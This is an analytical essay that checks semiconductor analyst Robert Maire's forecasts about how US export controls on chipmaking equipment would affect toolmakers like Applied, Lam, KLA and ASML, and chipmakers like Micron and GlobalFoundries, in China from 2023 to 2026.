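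These percentages make the surge look larger than it was, because sales to customers elsewhere had fallen. At Lam, China's share doubled from 24% in the December quarter of 2022 to 48% in the September quarter of 2023, but total sales fell from $5.28 billion to $3.48 billion. Sales to China therefore rose by roughly a third, from about $1.27 billion to $1.67 billion. Lam's China figures also include sales to foreign companies' fabs there, according to PolicyRisk's summary of Lam's annual filing, so not all of this equipment went to Chinese chipmakers.

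The industry totals follow the same pattern. Based on the Federal Reserve's figures for China and Lam's estimates of worldwide spending, China bought a little over 40% of the world's chipmaking tools in 2023, while spending in the rest of the world fell by about a third. Maire exaggerated only slightly when he claimed that China was close to buying half of the world's equipment.

### How the controls were supposed to backfire

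In *The Coming China Chipocalypse*, published on November 15, Maire (2023) argued that the controls would have "exactly the opposite effect of the intentions". In his view, they had frightened China into buying far more equipment than it needed. Once Chinese fabs installed it, they would flood the market with memory and mature chips, prices would collapse, and American chipmakers would suffer. The toolmakers would do well for a while and then lose their Chinese customers to Chinese competitors.

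There is good evidence that fear played a part. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Chinese chipmakers increased their orders from ASML ahead of the expected controls. The chipmakers had plenty of notice, since CSIS says American officials briefed the Chinese government on the October revision in advance.

It is harder to tell how much of the buying was due to fear. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that many of the Chinese orders dated from 2022 or earlier, according to Bits&Chips (2023). Customers elsewhere were asking ASML to delay their machines, and Chinese fabs took the delivery slots they gave up. Maire had expected the opposite for ASML in 2022. China's drive for self-sufficiency, which CSIS dated to 2018, would also have led it to buy many tools even without the October 2022 rules.

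According to Federal Reserve figures, China's equipment spending grew from $6.7 billion in 2017 to $21.8 billion in 2021, before the controls, and reached $35.5 billion in 2023. If it had kept growing after 2021 by the same dollar amount each year, it would have reached about $29 billion in 2023, or about $39 billion at the same percentage rate. The actual figure falls between these rough projections. China may have bought more than it otherwise would have, especially in a year when most of the industry was cutting back, but the total does not prove it.

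Maire next claimed that every machine sold to China reduces the demand for chips made elsewhere, because the industry is "somewhat of a zero sum game". A car needs only so many chips, and if a Chinese fab supplies them, a fab in Japan or the United States does not. The argument holds for a given year, but over several years the demand for chips can grow faster than Chinese capacity. It is also in some tension with his first claim, because if Chinese companies bought machines partly as a reserve against future bans, some of them would sit in storage for a time and make no chips.

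The fall in prices depends on how chipmakers treat the cost of their equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memory chip costs $7 to make, of which $4 pays for the machines and $3 for materials, labor and electricity. If the price drops from $8 to $5, the company loses $2 per chip. But it has already paid for the machines, so stopping production would lose it $4 per chip. So it and its competitors keep making chips, which keeps the price low. In a bad glut the price can fall close to $3, the marginal cost. At that price no company earns enough to replace its machines, and the ones that survive are those with other sources of money.

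This happens regularly in memory, and Maire was right that Chinese companies with state support could hold out longer than Micron. In his October 1 note on SemiWiki he had gone further, predicting that they would sell at whatever loss they needed to gain market share. He compared this to what Samsung had done in memory, except that the Chinese companies would have unlimited state money. The mechanism only starts when there is a glut, however, so his forecast depended on demand as much as on China.

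Maire claimed that China probably provided more than half of the toolmakers' profits because they charged Chinese customers higher prices, but he gave no figures. He also expected Chinese toolmakers to eventually take their business, though in February he had thought that copying the machines would take decades. Fuller found at the end of November 2023 that China had made little progress in replacing the critical foreign equipment.

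Even if every step of Maire's argument had been correct, the controls would not necessarily have backfired. BIS wanted to limit China's advanced chips, and it left most tools for mature chips alone. A flood of cheap mature chips would be a serious side effect, and Maire was early to warn investors about it, but China could produce those chips and still be short of AI processors.

### Micron, GlobalFoundries and the memory shortage

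Maire thought Micron and GlobalFoundries were the American companies most likely to be harmed. Micron sold memory, which buyers treat as largely interchangeable between suppliers, and GlobalFoundries made older logic chips for other companies. He expected California, the home of Applied, Lam and KLA, to gain at the expense of Idaho and New York, where the two chipmakers had fabs or planned to build them.

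Maire was wrong about demand for Micron's memory. In October 2023 he wrote that high-bandwidth memory for AI was scarce and that manufacturers would shift some capacity to it, but not enough to clear the glut, partly because a shortage of AI processors would limit how much memory was needed. Manufacturers ended up shifting so much capacity that ordinary memory ran short. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* forecasts higher prices and shortages in phones, laptops and hospital equipment, perhaps until 2028.

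Maire called Micron's new fabs in Boise and New York "a distant dream" and thought Chinese capacity could delay them indefinitely. In June 2025, Hutcheson put the company's American investment plans at $200 billion. Chen reported in *Incentives out, tariffs in* that Micron broke ground in upstate New York in January 2026.

The Chinese competition Maire predicted has arrived. According to the German research institute MERICS, Chinese companies have concentrated on mass-producing ordinary DRAM and NAND, while their foreign rivals turned to memory for AI. TrendForce describes the Chinese companies as rapidly gaining ground on Micron, the third-largest memory maker. But many buyers welcome this capacity during a shortage, and ChinaTalk reports that people from the Pentagon to Apple have wondered whether the United States should buy from CXMT, China's leading DRAM company. The price war Maire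 predicted could still come if Chinese fabs keep expanding after the shortage ends.

He was also right that the controls would set chipmakers against toolmakers. TrendForce reports that equipment makers are resisting a bill in Congress that would tighten the controls on memory tools.

GlobalFoundries does not make memory, so the AI boom did not rescue it in the same way. Maire wrote in 2023 that it would "never need a second fab in NY", yet by June 2025 it had announced $16 billion of expansion in the United States. Hutcheson attributes such plans partly to CHIPS Act subsidies, so they are poor evidence that the company has withstood Chinese prices. Maire also argued that SMIC had overtaken GlobalFoundries by reaching 7 nm, but this is weak evidence against the company because it had voluntarily stopped pursuing that node. The danger to its business comes from cheap Chinese chips made on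 the older nodes it still uses.

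## The revision of December 2024 and the toolmakers' business in China

By October 2024 the Chinese buying that had carried the toolmakers through a weak 2023 was slowing. ASML mistakenly published its quarterly results a day early, and its new orders were less than half what investors expected. The company also said its sales in China would return to a more "normalized" rate. Maire (2024), in *ASML surprise not a surprise (to us)*, called China's spending a "head fake" that investors had mistaken for lasting demand. As in 2023, he attributed the buying to fear of sanctions, and he said that even if Chinese fabs wanted to continue, Washington would eventually stop them.

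He expected the other toolmakers' business in China to decline after ASML's. Lithography machines take so long to build that fabs order them well before anything else, so a fab that has stopped ordering them will not need machines from Applied, Lam or KLA either. This rule is reasonable for an ordinary fab but less reliable for China, where multi-patterning raises the number of other tools needed for each lithography machine. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 47% to 27% in a single quarter at the end of 2024, according to TrendForce. China still accounted for 35% of Lam's sales in the summer of 2025.

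KLA gave a similar warning. Maire reported on SemiWiki on November 2 that China had slipped to 42% of KLA's business and would probably fall into the 30s in the December quarter. The company said, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, that Chinese customers were still absorbing the equipment they had bought over the past couple of years. It did not estimate what new sanctions might cost. Maire called the sanctions a "great unknown" and thought investors were ignoring them because the quarter had not been a disaster.

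SMIC then said that Chinese equipment orders would fall because there was too much capacity for mature chips. Maire (2024), in *More Headwinds*, took this as confirmation that China was "up to their eyeballs in equipment", some of it not yet switched on. He thought such a surplus could take years to clear. Two days later, on November 17, he described Applied's outlook as below expectations and named regulatory uncertainty as one reason for its shares' lower valuation.

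Before BIS issued the December rules, the toolmakers already expected to sell less in China. Any fall in 2025 would have had at least two causes, the rules and the surplus, which are hard to separate because fear of the rules had helped to create the surplus.

### Reactions to the December rules

SemiWiki lists no note by Maire on the rules of December 2. His next two notes, on December 20 and 23, covered a trade show in Tokyo and Micron's results. In the first, *If you believe in Hobbits you can believe in Rapidus*, Maire (2024) mentioned that China was slowing and that an article had confirmed his view of how toolmakers lobbied to keep selling there.

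Other commentators disagreed about how strict the rules were. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* called them a "bombshell" and listed eight major actions, starting with the limits on high-bandwidth memory. Guests on the ChinaTalk podcast saw loopholes. The toolmakers' shares rose on the day of the announcement, but Rhodium Group thought the package was tougher than investors did.

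The rise in share prices is poor evidence that the rules were weak. Prices rose because investors expected the toolmakers to earn more than they had feared. A ban on selling memory to Chinese AI companies could do a lot of damage in China without Applied losing any orders.

The investors were roughly right about the toolmakers. Applied Materials expected the December rules to cost it about $400 million in fiscal 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Applied Materials warns of revenue hit from new Chinese chip export restrictions* (2025). TrendForce reported that about half of the loss would fall in the quarter ending in April. Applied's worst-case estimate for the 2022 rules had been $2.5 billion.

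### Three ways to lose a sale in China

Applied published that estimate in February 2025, along with a sales forecast that disappointed investors. On February 16, SemiWiki published Maire's explanation that Applied was suffering from "share loss as well" as from the export rules. A toolmaker can lose a Chinese sale because a rule forbids it, because the customer has bought from a competitor, or because the customer already has enough machines. All three look the same in a quarterly revenue figure, but only a sale forbidden by a rule comes back when the government lifts the rule.

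Applied soon provided an unusually clear example of an export rule alone blocking sales to customers who still wanted the machines. In September 2025 BIS extended its license requirements to companies majority-owned by organizations on the Entity List. Applied estimated that this would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million, according to DQ India's *China turns U.S. sanctions into an equipment boom*. Washington suspended the rule after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports* reported that Applied's executives confirmed they could make about $600 million in sales after all. About $110 million of this was equipment that Applied could now ship one quarter late, according to AllMind.

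When customers have too many machines, by contrast, orders should fall for every supplier of the same kind of tool, including those whose governments still let them sell. The industry calls this digestion, and it should end when the customers have put the machines to use or when demand for their chips recovers.

When a toolmaker loses sales in China to a competitor, its sales fall relative to the competitor's, while Chinese fabs keep buying the same kind of machine. The best evidence would be each company's sales in China by type of tool, but the companies do not publish those figures. Their total sales in China are a rough substitute, because Applied, Lam and KLA sell different mixes of machines to different customers.

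The distinction between forbidden sales and sales lost to a competitor does not hold when a rule bars only some suppliers, because the others can still make the sales. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said that foreign rivals were still selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers outside the US had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American ones. A fab that has spent months adjusting its process to a Japanese machine may also have little reason to switch back if the rule is lifted.

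### Was Applied losing market share?

Applied's results for the quarter ending in January 2025 support the first half of Maire's claim, that the rules were not the whole explanation. TrendForce reported that China's share of Applied's sales had fallen to 31% from 45% a year earlier, and blamed stricter export controls. Total sales rose 7% to $7.17 billion over the same period, so the percentages imply that quarterly sales to China fell from about $3 billion to $2.2 billion. That $800 million drop was twice what Applied expected the December rules to cost it in the whole fiscal year, and the rules had been in force for less than two months of the quarter.

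It is less clear whether the rest went to competitors. Applied's annual filings show that its sales in China grew by about 40%, from $7.2 billion in fiscal 2023 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. Equipment spending in China grew by about 35% in calendar 2024, according to SEMI. Sales at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, also grew by about 35% that year, to nearly 30 billion yuan, and sales at AMEC, which specializes in etch machines, grew by about 45%, to 9 billion yuan. So AMEC was probably gaining on its foreign competitors, but Naura was only keeping up with its market. These figures cover slightly different periods and include some other businesses of the Chinese companies, but they do not show Applied losing ground in China before the end of 2024.

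During 2025, China's share of Applied's sales went from 31% in the January quarter to 25% in the next, then to 35% and back to 29%. Large shipments to a few fabs are a likelier reason for these swings than a steady loss of customers to a Chinese supplier. If customers were leaving, the share would hardly jump by ten percentage points in three months.

The case for share loss became stronger late in the year. AllMind noted that Applied's China revenue was falling while KLA's and Lam's was rising, as would happen if competitors were taking its business. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the question "the big debate" about the company and said Applied was "adamant" that it had not lost share. Applied said it had seen the slowdown earlier than others. This is plausible because Applied has a large business in tools for mature chips, where China had the biggest surplus.

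By December, however, Applied seems to have conceded some loss of market share. A post by the analyst Sravan Kundojjala, which AI Gossip (2025) republished, said the company had admitted losing up to two percentage points in 2025, partly because Chinese toolmakers had made progress and partly because of weakness in mature chips. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, reached a similar conclusion about the company's worldwide business. A lower worldwide share does not prove losses inside China, since Applied would also lose share if Chinese fabs bought less and TSMC bought more from Applied's rivals. Maire was probably right about the direction, and he raised the possibility months before it became a general debate, though he had little evidence for it in February.

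His better evidence concerned KLA. On November 2, 2024, he wrote that it had lost its low-end reticle inspection business in China. A reticle is the plate that carries the circuit pattern a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, so a defect in it can end up on every chip. Maire had heard that a Chinese company founded only in 2016 was selling a good enough inspection machine for a small fraction of KLA's price. He thought KLA could only give up the business. KLA had already lost its technical lead at the high end to Lasertec of Japan. Its reticle inspection revenue was up 6% in a year, compared with 36% for wafer inspection.

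Maire did not name the Chinese company, and he was relying on what he had heard. But unlike his claim about Applied, this account included a particular machine, a competitor and a reason for customers to switch, which was price. That reason also complicates his 2023 argument that the controls would create the toolmakers' Chinese competitors. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China adopted targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in September 2015, years before the controls. The controls gave Chinese fabs another, probably strong, reason to buy local machines, but some would have bought a cheap and adequate machine anyway.

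### The fall of August 2025

Lam was doing well in China in the summer of 2025. On August 3 Maire reported on SemiWiki that China made up 35% of Lam's business and the United States "a measly 6%". He saw this as exposure, as he had in 2023, and asked whether the industry was heading for a pause.

Two weeks later he wrote about a "China collapse" at Applied. The company had forecast sales of about $6.7 billion for the quarter ending in October, down from a record $7.3 billion. Maire estimated that it would lose $500 million of sales in China, where "indigestion & export issues" were finally having an effect, and another $500 million at TSMC, which had changed the timing of its new fabs. These losses total $1 billion, but the expected fall was only $600 million, so Applied must have expected to sell more to other customers.

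Maire's explanation was close to the company's. Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, blamed uneven demand from leading-edge customers and said China was still absorbing existing capacity, according to the South China Morning Post. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* added that Applied had a backlog of license applications and assumed Washington would approve none of them in the next quarter. Hsiao, in *Applied Materials warns of $500M China sales drop in Q4 FY 2025*, gave the same $500 million figure for China as Maire. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of the drop was due to pending licenses and how much to weaker demand.

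"Collapse" overstated the decline in the toolmakers' China business. Applied's China revenue fell by 23% in the October quarter, slightly more than the company had forecast, but China still provided 29% of its sales. Over their 2025 fiscal years, Applied, Lam and KLA together took in about $19 billion from China. KLA had expected a decline of about 20% there in calendar 2025, according to TrendForce. A summary in Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* attributes a figure of that size to export controls alone, although in October 2024, before the new rules existed, KLA had already predicted lower Chinese demand.

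### Congress and the controls of 2026

On October 12, 2025, just after the House committee published its report on the toolmakers, Maire wrote that Congress had finally woken up to the problem of China "long after cows are gone". Committee members had written to Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron about their sales to China by November 15, 2024, when Maire mentioned the letters in a note. According to the report, companies now under American restrictions accounted for 45% of the combined China revenue of four of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024.

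If Maire meant the machines already in Chinese fabs, he had a point, because no new rule can take them back. But Washington can still restrict their spare parts and repairs. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to every facility run by SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC and Huawei, according to the bill's sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill would also give allied governments 150 days to show progress in matching American controls on chipmaking tools. After that, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to foreign tools.

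The bill could remove the disadvantage to Applied that Dickerson complained about, since it would stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from serving customers that American companies cannot. It would also end some of the business that all of these companies still have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, The Next Web reported, and China's commerce ministry warned that it would disrupt the global chip supply chain. It had not become law by July 22, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Tool shipments to Hua Hong, one of the five companies the bill names, also stopped in April.

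The administration has been less eager. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in 2026 that BIS had updated the chip controls every year under President Biden but had made no substantive change since December 2024. The rule on majority-owned companies would have been a substantive change, but Washington suspended it. Maire's warnings of ever tighter sanctions were therefore wrong for most of this period, at least as far as the published rules go, although leaving license applications unapproved can have much the same effect as tighter rules.

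TrendForce reported that Applied nevertheless expected equipment spending in China to fall in 2026. Chinese suppliers were becoming more visible, and DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls* reported that they dominated that year's SEMICON China trade show while Applied and ASML kept a low profile.

Customers elsewhere have more than made up for it. In October 2024 Maire argued that AI was too small a part of the chip market to produce a full recovery alone. By August 2026 demand for AI chips had led TSMC to plan investment of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year. Longport's *Windfall Ahead, AMAT Gets Cold Feet?* put the growth of Applied's chip equipment business at 18% in a single quarter.
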